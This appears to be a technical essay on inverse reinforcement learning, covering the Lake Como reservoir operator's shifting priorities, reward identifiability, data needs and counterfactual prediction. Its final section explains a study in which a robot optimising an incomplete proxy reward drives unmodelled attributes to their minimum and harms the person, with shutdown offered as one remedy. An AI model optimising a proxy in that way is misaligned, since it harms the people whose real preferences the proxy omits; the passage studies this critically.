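The pooled weights do not match any of the last three periods. They suggest that the operator cares somewhat more about preventing floods than about meeting the farms' demand. In the separate fits, flood control ranked second until 1988, then outweighed everything else combined, and then had no weight. A regulator who relied on the pooled weights in 2005 would have expected the operator to keep giving up water to prevent floods.

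Likmeta and colleagues checked the pooled weights against a set of efficient policies from an earlier study. The historical operation was almost efficient, with very good flood control and large water deficits. This supports the idea that flood control came first overall, but either a constant preference or an average of several different ones could produce that result.

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. The flood penalty is never worse than −1, while the demand feature is measured in units of water. Unless Likmeta and colleagues rescaled the features, which they do not mention, the pooled weights imply that a shortage of 1.4 units is as bad as the worst flood penalty. Changes in the weights between periods are therefore more informative than differences between weights within one period.

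### Did the operator's priorities change?

Likmeta and colleagues attribute the shifts to the operator's experiences. A flood in 1987 raised the lake to its highest level on record, and more floods followed, which could explain the emphasis on flood control from 1989. Extreme droughts in the summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006 could explain the later emphasis on water. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose five regimes partly because that division was easy to interpret, so the match with known events is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. They also started from the view that the operator's priorities had changed over the decades, which they took as given in an earlier workshop paper, *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2020).

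The timing suggests different explanations for the two shifts. An operator with a constant, curved preference would react to scarcity during the drought itself, and the last regime begins in 2003, the first of the drought years. If the droughts had gradually made the operator more afraid of shortage, we might expect a later start. The emphasis on flood control, however, begins two years after the flood of 1987, which falls in a regime with a much lower flood weight. Likmeta and colleagues wonder why the new regime did not begin in 1988. A new attitude, rule or operator would explain a delay more easily than a curved preference would. But a model with only five regimes is unlikely to give a single unusual year its own weights, and the boundaries may be uncertain by a year or more.

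The size of the 1989 shift is also hard to explain by ordinary diminishing returns. The weight on demand was 1.4 times the weight on flood control before 1989 and at most 0.06 times afterwards, a fall of at least 22-fold. If the value of water were ln(x) and the slope for flooding were constant, the farms would have needed at least 22 times as much water after 1989. A reward with sharp thresholds or one with the wrong features could produce a change this large.

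Likmeta and colleagues warn that poorly chosen features usually lead to all the weight falling on one feature. The flood weight of 0.94 is close to that. The flood weight of 0 after 2003 is also suspicious. Since the method doesn't allow negative weights, the 0 may mean that a negative weight would have fitted better, perhaps because flood control was standing in for something the features left out.

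The lake level is an obvious candidate. In a simplified version of the problem, suppose an analyst uses only the flood and drought penalties and considers only their effect on the same day. A release r is then best when

w_F(120 − r)/115² = w_L(r − 5)/495²,

where w_F is the flood weight and w_L the drought weight. If the operator typically releases 119.6 units, the flood weight must be 0.94. It falls to 0.54 if the typical release is 115, and to 0.20 if it is 100. An operator who releases less in a dry year simply because the lake is low would therefore appear to have stopped worrying about floods. The full method also includes demand and follows the effects over a year, so these figures don't explain the actual results, but they show how sensitive the weights could be to a missing lake level.

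Climate change can also alter which releases are best, even when priorities stay the same. *Considering Hydrological Change in Reservoir Planning and Management* examines a strategy for Lake Maggiore, another regulated Alpine lake, in which the operating policy is re-optimised every year as the hydrology changes, while the aims remain irrigation and flood control. Likmeta and colleagues' method allows for such adaptation because it estimates the effects of releases from each period's records. Climate change would still distort the inferred preferences if the operator's true preferences were curved, if an important feature were missing, or if the operator had kept an old policy that no longer suited the inflows.

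Staff changes are another possibility. Likmeta and colleagues refer to a single operator, but 65 years is longer than a normal career, and they do not report who ran the dam in each period.

The large improvement from one regime to two is good evidence that one set of weights on these features does not describe the whole record well, but much weaker evidence that a person's priorities changed. Likmeta and colleagues acknowledge that they needed expert knowledge to choose the number of regimes, that the boundaries are sometimes inaccurate, and that the results depend heavily on the features.

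### Fear after a disaster, or one stable trade-off

*Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2018) proposes a mechanism for real changes in priorities, in which a recent bad result for one objective makes the operator care more about it. The paper links this to availability bias, people's tendency to judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples.

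The model represents the operator's decision as a negotiation between computer agents, one for flood control and one for water supply. Each agent prefers the policies best for its own objective, and from time to time they negotiate a compromise. Recent outcomes determine how firmly each agent bargains, so after a flood the flood-control agent concedes less and the compromise moves in its direction. The model tracked changing preferences on a synthetic lake, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that real operators behave this way.

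An earlier version, *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015), simulated 50 years at Lake Como and reproduced the observed releases well. *Modelling water operators' time varying risk aversion* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2016) mentions shifting rainy seasons and crop prices as other possible influences on the trade-off. Crop prices don't quite fit either explanation. If the price of maize doubles, water becomes more valuable even when the lake is full, but the operator may be no more afraid of drought than before. An analyst who included the price as a feature could keep the weights constant.

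Giuliani and Castelletti (2024), in *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, inferred a single trade-off between flood control and water supply at Lake Como. They then computed a policy for that trade-off, and in simulation it closely reproduced the lake's observed behaviour. A single trade-off may be enough for some purposes. Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) also note, in *Inferring human preferences in multisector systems via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that most global hydrological models use preset rules that distinguish only between irrigation reservoirs and all others. Even an average trade-off for each reservoir could improve on those rules.

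However, a close match does not prove that the operator's preferences were constant. Physical limits and the inflow largely determine a lake's level, so policies with different weights may produce similar levels most of the time. The choice of weights may matter only on a few days before a flood or during a drought.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test compares the same conditions in different periods. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the value of water has always been ln(x), or whether it is linear with a weight that rose from 0.5 to 2 in 2003. The two explanations predict these slopes:

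| Conditions | Constant value of ln(x) | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wet day before 2003 (x = 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry day before 2003 (x = 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wet day after 2003 (x = 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dry day after 2003 (x = 0.5) | 2 | 2 |

An analyst can distinguish the two explanations only by using dry days before 2003 and wet days after it. A 65-year record probably contains some of both, and the analyst should concentrate on them. Both explanations could also be partly right, so the analyst can fit a reward of c·ln(x) with a separate c for each period and check whether c changes.

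The analyst also has to compare decisions made under similar forecasts, since operators who expect drier summers will store more water in May even if their preferences haven't changed. Decisions made in the last hours before a flood peak are useful because they depend less on expectations about next summer.

If several wet years follow a drought, the weights should change differently under each explanation. If the preference is constant and curved, they should return to their old values as soon as water is plentiful again. In Mason and colleagues' model, the operator stays cautious for a while and relaxes as the bad results become less recent. If a new operator caused the change, the weights should not return just because it rains.

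Likmeta and colleagues' regimes are not well suited to this test, because each one must consist of consecutive years. The method can't group a wet year in the 1970s with a wet year after 2003, even if the operator had the same priorities in both. The same article groups highway drivers with similar goals, and an analyst could group years at the dam in the same way, ignoring their order. Likmeta and colleagues rejected this approach because it disregards the sequence of events and because estimates from single years are noisy. But if the groups separated wet years from dry ones, and each included years from every decade, that would be strong evidence for a curved preference or a missing feature.

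An analyst can test each model on years that were not used to fit it. Teräsvirta reports that Granger advised economists to reserve at least 20% of their data for testing a non-linear model against a linear one, and to accept the non-linear model only if the evidence was clear-cut. At Lake Como, 20% is 13 years, so the analyst could fit the models to records up to 1997 and predict releases from 1998 to 2010. A regime model that carries its last weights forward would predict a continued emphasis on flood control during the droughts. A constant curved reward could predict the shift towards saving water in 2003, because it responds to conditions instead of dates. Granger intended his advice for series whose statistical behaviour is stable, so a model may fail this test because its preferences are wrong or only because its inflows are. Giving every model the actual inflows would help to separate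 these causes.

If the analyst instead held out random years from within each regime, the test would be easier for the regime model. It could estimate the 1995 weights from 1994 and 1996 data, without explaining why they differed from the 1975 weights.

Finally, the analyst could ask the people who run the dam. In one interview, the analyst could have an operator choose between pairs of plans that differ in both flood risk and water supply, first for a year with plenty of water and then for a dry one. The operator's priorities are unlikely to change within an hour, so trading flood risk against water supply at different rates in the two halves would be evidence of a curved preference. Such answers may not match what operators do under pressure, and a current operator can't speak for the person in charge in 1989. For the earlier shifts, the analyst would need to talk to retired staff and look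 for minutes, letters and instructions from the months after the 1987 flood. The analyst might then learn whether the operators had become more cautious, had received new orders or had left.

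## What flexible rewards need in order to be identified

A reward that can take any form and change every day can fit any record of releases, so an analyst would learn nothing about the Lake Como operator from a good fit. An analyst who can't tell whether the operator's preferences were curved or changing could use such a reward to avoid assuming they were linear or constant, but would have to restrict it or find other evidence to learn more about them.

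### All the rewards that explain a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that explains a given policy under the Boltzmann model. Suppose the problem ends after a known number of steps, and the policy gives every action some probability. Choose any numbers νₜ(s), one for each state and step, with ν equal to zero once the problem has ended. With σ = 1, the reward

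rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

leads to exactly this policy, and every reward that does so has this form.

The formula follows from the planning equations. Under the Boltzmann model, log πₜ(a|s) = Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s), where Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp Qₜ(s,a) and Qₜ(s,a) = rₜ(s,a) + γE[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]. Substituting for Qₜ and rearranging gives the formula, with V in place of ν.

We can show that any ν works by starting at the last step, where Q = r = log π + ν because nothing follows. The probabilities add up to 1, so the exponentials of Q add up to exp(ν), which makes V equal to ν and the probability of each action equal to π. One step earlier, the reward plus the future value γE[ν] again gives Q = log π + ν, and the same argument applies at every step back to the first.

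The numbers ν are therefore the values of being in each state, and behaviour does not constrain them. If the analyst sets them all to zero, the reward is log π, which only restates how often the operator takes each action. This reward also describes an operator who never plans, because every future state is worth the same.

The three rewards below all perfectly fit the operator who stores a unit of water in May 73% of the time and uses it for electricity the other 27%. The calculations ignore discounting and leave out the term for May's own value, which is the same for both actions. With ν at zero, storing has a reward of log 0.73 = −0.31 and electricity a reward of −1.31, so the operator seems to enjoy storing water for its own sake. If having the water in July is worth 2, the reward for storing falls to −2.31, and the operator seems to prefer electricity and to store water only for July.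 If having the water in July is worth −10, the reward for storing rises to 9.69, and the operator seems to love storing water but dread having it in July.

Economists reached a similar result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

### Counting the unknowns

An agent on a grid of 25 squares chooses among 5 actions at each of 50 steps. A reward that can differ for every square, action and step has 25 × 5 × 50 = 6,250 values. The policy has the same number of probabilities, but the five for each square and step add up to 1, so only 5,000 are independent. The policy therefore leaves 1,250 dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each νₜ(s).

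Restricting the reward reduces the number of unknowns:

| Reward | Unknown values |
|---|---|
| Any form, changing at every step | 6,250 |
| Any form, changing five times | 750 |
| Two unknown features, weights changing at every step | 346 |
| Any form, constant | 125 |
| Two known features, weights changing at every step | 100 |
| Two known features, constant weights | 2 |

Only the first reward has more unknowns than the 5,000 numbers in the policy. Constant weights and a short list of features therefore help to identify the reward as well as restricting it. Either assumption alone removes most of the unknowns, so an analyst who doubts one may be able to relax it and keep the other.

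Enough equations are needed to identify the reward, but they may not suffice, because some may repeat the same information. The count also assumes that the analyst knows the policy exactly. If each year at a dam counts as a run of 50 weekly decisions, 50 years of records contain 2,500 decisions, half the number of probabilities to estimate.

### Knowing the reward for one action

The analyst could instead use outside knowledge to fix the 1,250 free dimensions. Kang describes the anchor-action assumption, under which the reward for one action in each state is known. At the last step, ν(s) is then the known reward minus the log-probability of that action. The analyst can work backwards to find all the other values.

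Suppose July is the last step and doing nothing has a reward of 0. With an empty lake the operator can only do nothing, so ν is 0. With a full lake the operator does nothing 13.5% of the time, so ν is −log 0.135 = 2. If storing water in May also has a reward of 0, the 73% storage rate implies that the reward for electricity is 1.

The inferred rewards are correct only if the anchor is correct. If the operator enjoys seeing a full lake, and doing nothing in July is really worth 1 when the lake is full, then the full lake is worth 3 and the reward for electricity is 2. The operator would make the same releases with or without this enjoyment.

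### When behaviour identifies a constant reward

A constant reward is easier to identify if the decision-maker knows when the problem will end. Suppose a dam is due for demolition in June. Storing water in May is useless, and the operator uses it for electricity 73% of the time, whereas in a normal year the operator stores it 73% of the time. The log-odds of storing are −1 in the demolition year and 1 in a normal year, so having the water in July must be worth 2. This reasoning works only if the operator's reward for electricity is the same in both years.

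Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for problems with a known end and a known final reward. The choices at the last step determine how the rewards for different actions compare within each state, which leaves one unknown per state. Earlier choices can determine these unknowns if the agent can reach every state from the starting point in the same number of steps, and if different sequences of actions divide its time among the states in enough different ways to give one independent equation per state. The exact policy then identifies a reward that doesn't change over time, up to an added constant. For example, an agent that starts in the corner of a 5-by-5 grid, can stay where it is and always moves as intended can reach every square within eight moves, so nine steps are enough to identify the reward.

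The conditions fail if the states alternate between two groups, such as summer and winter. Adding 1 to every summer reward and subtracting 1/γ from every winter reward changes no decision, so behaviour can't show which season the operator prefers. An analyst who puts the season in the state may create this problem.

If the problem never ends and the policy is the same at every step, the 25 squares provide only 100 independent probabilities from which to infer 125 rewards. The 25 values ν(s) therefore remain undetermined, even though the reward does not change over time. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can determine them, but many policies are not consistent with any such reward.

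### A second discount factor or environment

Observing a second decision-maker with the same reward but a different discount factor can also identify a constant reward. Someone with a discount factor of 0.25 acts mainly on immediate rewards, while someone with 0.95 also weighs the distant future. Shaping terms that cancel at one discount factor do not cancel at another, so comparing the two people's behaviour reveals these terms.

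The mathematics is the same for different discount factors or different environments. Writing the shared reward once for each decision-maker gives

log π¹(a|s) − γ₁E₁[ν¹(s′)] + ν¹(s) = log π²(a|s) − γ₂E₂[ν²(s′)] + ν²(s).

On the grid, this gives 125 equations for 50 unknown values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when 49 of the equations are independent. The test needs only the discount factors and the effects of actions, so an analyst can run it before collecting any behaviour. If the analyst assumes a linear reward, fewer features make identification easier.

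Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, fitting the reward from six random starting points. When they used only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the fits reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but recovered the wrong rewards. When they added a policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six fits came close to the true reward, apart from a constant.

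Earlier work assumed that the analyst knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) criticises this assumption as unrealistic and develops algorithms for the case where the reward and the discount factors are all unknown. Small errors in the estimated policies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two decision problems are too similar.

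A new reservoir upstream of the dam could provide a second environment. But an analyst who compares the dam's releases before and after the reservoir was built has to assume that the operator's reward stayed the same, and that assumption may be what is in doubt. Comparing two dams run by the same people in the same years would avoid this problem if the operators want the same things at both.

Some ambiguities remain however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. We cannot infer a reward for rain from the behaviour of any set of operators. This does not harm predictions of releases, but it matters to someone who wants to compare how satisfied the operator was in different years.

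### Choosing which environments to observe

If researchers can change the environment, they can choose the changes that reveal the most about the reward. Villin and colleagues do this for a constant linear reward with known features. After trying each available environment, their method chooses the one expected to reveal the most about the poorly known parts of the reward. They prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations cannot reduce the other, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

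In tests on 100 simulated mazes, a version of the method that skipped the initial round needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

In another test, the researchers inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations and used them in 1,000 new environments. When the original environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the largest loss averaged 0.126 with the same version of the method and 0.196 with cycling. A reward inferred from a single environment lost 0.244, more than the 0.200 lost by copying the demonstrated behaviour.

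### The fewest switches

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay let the reward take any form and change at any step, but they look for one that explains the policy with as few changes as possible. Likmeta and colleagues chose the number of regimes in advance in their Lake Como study, but this method doesn't require the analyst to do so.

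Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then does the same for the steps before that stretch, and repeats until it reaches the beginning. It checks whether one reward explains a stretch by solving a set of linear equations. To find where a stretch begins, it repeatedly halves the range of possible starting steps instead of checking every one.

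Taking the longest possible stretch each time gives a division with as few switches as possible. If no constant reward can explain steps 31 to 50, every explanation must include a switch in that range. The algorithm puts the switch as early as possible, which leaves as few steps as possible still to explain.

The choice of reward for a later stretch also can't make behaviour in an earlier stretch harder to explain. If the later reward changes the value of each state at the boundary by h(s), the analyst can add h(s) − γE[h(s′)] to every reward in the earlier stretch. This is potential shaping, so the behaviour stays the same, and the earlier reward function stays constant within that stretch. The published proof adjusts only the last reward in the earlier stretch, which would make the reward function vary, but adjusting every reward in that stretch fixes the proof.

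The algorithm finds the fewest switches, but more than one set of dates may be possible. If a switch at step 28 or step 31 would fit equally well, it reports step 28. An analyst who wants to link a switch to a flood or a drought should also work out the latest possible date.

### Scarce data make preferences look constant

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 25-square grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. The initial reward had values between 0 and 1. At each switch they added a random amount to every value, with a maximum that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. They repeated the test with ten different rewards.

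With limited data, they estimate the policy from how often the agent takes each action and allow a margin of error around each log-probability. A constant reward counts as explaining a stretch if its predictions stay within these margins. The table shows the average number of switches found and the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the recovered stretches match the true ones exactly and averages 0 for random guesses.

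| Trajectories | Switches found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm recovered all five switches exactly from 8 million trajectories, but found only about one from 200,000 because the margins were wider. If the agent visited all squares equally often and took some action 20% of the time, the margin on that action's log-probability would be about 0.02 with 8 million trajectories and 0.14 with 200,000. With a wider margin, a constant reward can fit the data despite more real changes. As long as the true rewards fit within the margins, the algorithm may find too few switches but never too many.

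Finding few switches in a short record is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences were stable. The sample sizes don't apply directly to the dam, since this reward had 125 values and the changes were small. An analyst with three known features needs far less data. But Lake Como has only 65 yearly runs, and an analyst who used this method there without features would probably conclude that the operator's preferences never changed.

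A preference for few switches is one possible assumption about how rewards change. Krishnamurthy assumes that the reward jumps between values with fixed probabilities, but only to analyse how well the tracking method works. The method itself doesn't require these probabilities.

### The fewest shared features

If preferences drift rather than jump, a reward with few switches describes them poorly. Shehab and colleagues instead let the weights change at every step but require the reward to use as few features as possible. The analyst doesn't need to know the features beforehand.

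The rewards can be written as a table of 125 rows and 50 columns, with one column for each step. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its columns, so if every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, the rank is 2. Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank table that explains the policy. Searching for it directly is very hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead.

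The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Suppose an operator gives flooding a weight of 1 and shortage 0 on one day, and reverses them the next. The table of weights has two singular values of 1, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 2. If the operator instead keeps the first day's weights on both days, the table has only one nonzero singular value, 1.41, so its rank is 1 and its norm is 1.41. Minimising the norm tends to remove weak patterns, though it doesn't always give the lowest possible rank. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably.

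In a test with one feature for a home square and one for a water square, the method recovered both features and their changing weights from the exact policy. Dynamic IRL, which assumes that weights drift in small random steps, gave a noisier version, but Shehab and colleagues gave it far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. The rewards don't determine the individual features, just as they don't determine the individual maps in dynamic IRL. Shehab and colleagues therefore used the true features to choose which mixture of features to display, which an analyst with real data cannot do.

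### Testing the rewards on new grids

Shehab and colleagues also inferred rewards from an agent's exact policy on an open grid, then used them to predict its behaviour on two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had "sticky" squares where any action left the agent in place 80% of the time. The scores appear to be average log-likelihoods per decision, so values closer to zero are better and random guessing would score −1.609.

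| Prediction based on | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few shared features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The reward with few shared features came close to the true reward on both grids. The constant reward predicted better than dynamic IRL on the grid with barriers, even though the true weights changed over time as dynamic IRL assumes. On the sticky grid, dynamic IRL predicted better. Allowing weights to change therefore does not guarantee better predictions, even when the true weights do change.

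Copying the old policy did better than the constant reward on both grids, and better than dynamic IRL on one of them. As in Villin and colleagues' experiment, a poorly identified reward can be less useful in a new environment than no reward.

The comparison was uneven. Shehab and colleagues gave the constant-reward method the true features, while their own method had to find them. Both baselines used rewards that depend only on the state, which usually helps rewards transfer. The researchers report one score per grid and no measure of how much it would vary for other rewards. All the results start from the exact policy, so they don't show how well the rewards would transfer if the analyst had only a few demonstrations.

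### How much data each form of reward needs

For a linear reward with constant weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error after n trajectories is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of weights. This holds when the true reward is in the model and actions have deterministic outcomes, and no method can do much better in that case. If the model is wrong, the 1/n rate still holds, but the estimate approaches the weights that fit best within that model. The paper's error measure gives less importance to errors that barely affect behaviour, so a weight with little influence on the operator's choices may still be far from its true value.

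By this rate, if an analyst divides a 65-year record into five equal regimes and fits each separately, each set of weights has about five times the squared error of weights fitted to the whole record. Dividing the record is worthwhile only if the weights changed by more than this extra error.

A constant reward that can take any smooth form needs more data. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, find that the squared error falls in proportion to

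N^(−2β/(2β+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of decisions, β measures how smoothly the value of each action varies with the state, and d is now the number of quantities that describe the state. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate for rewards this flexible. With β = 2, which allows curves without sudden changes of slope, the amount of data needed to halve the typical error is:

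| Reward | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Linear in known features | 4 times as much |
| Smooth, 1 quantity | 6 times as much |
| Smooth, 5 quantities | 23 times as much |
| Smooth, 10 quantities | 128 times as much |

Even unlimited data would not lead this method to the operator's true reward. Among the rewards that explain the policy, Belomestny and colleagues select the one with the smallest average square. Everyone who analyses the same behaviour then gets the same answer, but there is no reason to expect the operator's true reward to be the smallest.

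### What each relaxation requires

- **A constant reward of any form.** The analyst needs a known end date, a second environment or discount factor, or a known reward for one action in each state. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. At the dam, the best source may be a second lake with the same operators.
- **Known features with changing weights.** The analyst needs an assumption about change, such as few switches or slow drift, and enough data from each period to estimate its weights.
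- **Unknown features with changing weights.** The features must be few and stay the same over time, and the analyst needs a very accurate estimate of the policy at every step. To interpret the features separately, the analyst also needs a reason to prefer one mixture of them over another.
- **Any form at any time.** More records of the same kind cannot identify this reward, and neither can environments observed in different years. The analyst needs evidence from the same period as the choices, such as operators' answers about hypothetical plans or a reliable value for one action. Contracts that put a price on undelivered water might supply such a value, if the operator really bears the cost.

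## Using a recovered reward for prediction, planning and AI training

A reward that reproduces past behaviour can still do harm when conditions change, or when a planner searches for the behaviour that scores highest under it. In the grid-world transfer test, using some inferred rewards gave worse results than copying the old policy. Economists have worked out which changes in conditions are safe.

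### Predictions that survive an arbitrary payoff

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so economists usually choose one by fixing some of its values in advance, often at zero. They call rewards payoffs and this step a normalisation. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) examined which predictions about new conditions stay the same whatever values the economist picks, in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. They assumed that the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

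Potential shaping explains their main results. Suppose two rewards fit the dam's records equally well, so they differ only by a shaping term, γE[h(s′)] − h(s). If the government adds a fixed amount g to the reward for some action, both rewards rise by g and still differ by the same shaping term, so they predict the same new behaviour. Their predictions also match if the government bans an action, provided the effects of the other actions stay the same. But if a policy raises the reward for one action by 10%, the shaping term for that action also grows by 10% and no longer cancels, so the two rewards can predict different behaviour. The shaping term also generally fails to cancel when the effects of actions change, as with the new reservoir upstream.

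The amount g has to be in the same units as the reward. To predict the response to a payment in euros, the analyst must also know how much the operator values a euro.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9, operating has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10. An economist who knows the firm's choices and its profits before fixed costs still can't recover all three numbers, so has to set one of them to zero. With the scrap value at zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. With the fixed cost at zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value 120. Both versions reproduce the firm's past behaviour perfectly. The table shows how likely the firm is to enter when demand is low:

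| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry subsidy of 10% of the cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are identical for the real firm because 10% of 9 is 0.9. In the first wrong model, the percentage subsidy acts as a tax because the estimated entry cost is negative. In the second, the subsidy is worth more than 11, so the firm can profit by entering and leaving repeatedly.

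Restricting the form of the payoff allows more predictions if the restriction is correct. Both wrong models correctly predicted how the firm would respond to a change in the pattern of demand, because the unknown costs did not depend on demand and the firm could not influence demand. This result doesn't directly apply to the dam, where the inflow changes the lake level and therefore the operator's later options.

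The same paper analyses real data on American farmland, where landowners decide each year whether to plant crops. Earlier work had set the fixed part of the payoff from not planting to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale price of land to estimate this part, and rejected the assumption that it was zero. Both versions of the model predict that a 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by about 5.7%.

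The two versions predict opposite effects from a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year can reduce the need for fertiliser, so the researchers represented the tax as a rise in the cost of replanting, equal to 10% of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the sign used here matches the article's explanation and results.) With resale prices, the estimated benefit averages about $110 an acre, so the tax is $11 and the model predicts less cropland. With the payoff fixed at zero, the estimated benefit is about −$1,860, so the supposed tax becomes a subsidy of $186 and the model predicts more cropland.

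Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. If every reward doubles, all the reward functions that fit the old choices still predict the same new choices, but they imply different gains in the decision-maker's welfare. If the decision-maker instead receives a fixed payment, the functions predict the same choices and the same welfare gain.

A road closure removes an action available to drivers, so its effect on a single driver is in principle predictable. But it also sends traffic onto other roads, and Tran and colleagues point out that analysts then need a model of how travellers affect one another.

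When a prediction does depend on the normalisation, an analyst can report a range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) compute the lowest and highest outcomes among all payoffs that fit the data and meet mild conditions, such as positive entry costs. They re-examined a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue brought the highest net return and subsidising the cost of entry the lowest. This ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, provided a firm's scrap value was the same in every state. Without that assumption, subsidising entry could be the best policy.

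### Optimising a reward that omits features

Planning with a recovered reward can work well. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Route planning is a favourable case because the planner can only choose among existing roads, most of which drivers already use. A planner with more freedom can do more damage by sacrificing whatever the reward leaves out.

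Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to make this reward as high as possible. Resources are limited, and lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. So if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

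Their main theorem gives the condition under which every such proxy eventually does harm. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person. More exactly, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

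Suppose x is water supply and y is flood protection, both measured relative to a normal year, and x + y cannot exceed 0. The operator's utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), so each further loss of either one lowers utility more than the last. A normal year has a utility of −2. A planner that maximises only supply will reduce flood protection to its minimum. If that minimum is 1 below normal, utility falls to −3.1; at 5 below it falls to −148, and at 10 below to about −22,000.

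With the same limit but a linear utility of x + 2y, the result depends on which attribute the planner ignores. Ignoring flood protection is harmful, but ignoring supply is beneficial, because each unit of supply lost frees resources for a unit of protection, which is worth twice as much. Harm is therefore guaranteed only if there is some curvature in either the preferences or the limit on resources.

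In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a website recommends content, and its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system's proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two together, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two are about 7.07 and the others are 0. The designers' true reward is linear with constant weights, so the harm comes entirely from the missing features. The total falls no further because pushing a score below zero would use up attention again. The unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that keep freeing resources as they fall.

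One remedy is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But this is hard to do, because there are probably many omitted attributes and nobody has a list of them.

The other remedy is to replace the proxy regularly, since a series of simple proxies can serve a preference that never changes, like the hourly weights at the Daecheong reservoir. If the robot might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources in this way, the person can base the proxy on the attributes for which a little more of the limited resource currently adds the most utility. Small improvements in the proxy then increase utility. At the start of the example, a little more attention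 to revenue or engagement adds seven times as much utility as the same attention to either of the other two attributes. Once all four scores reach 5, extra attention adds the same utility to each, so improving the proxy is no longer guaranteed to increase utility and the designers should stop.

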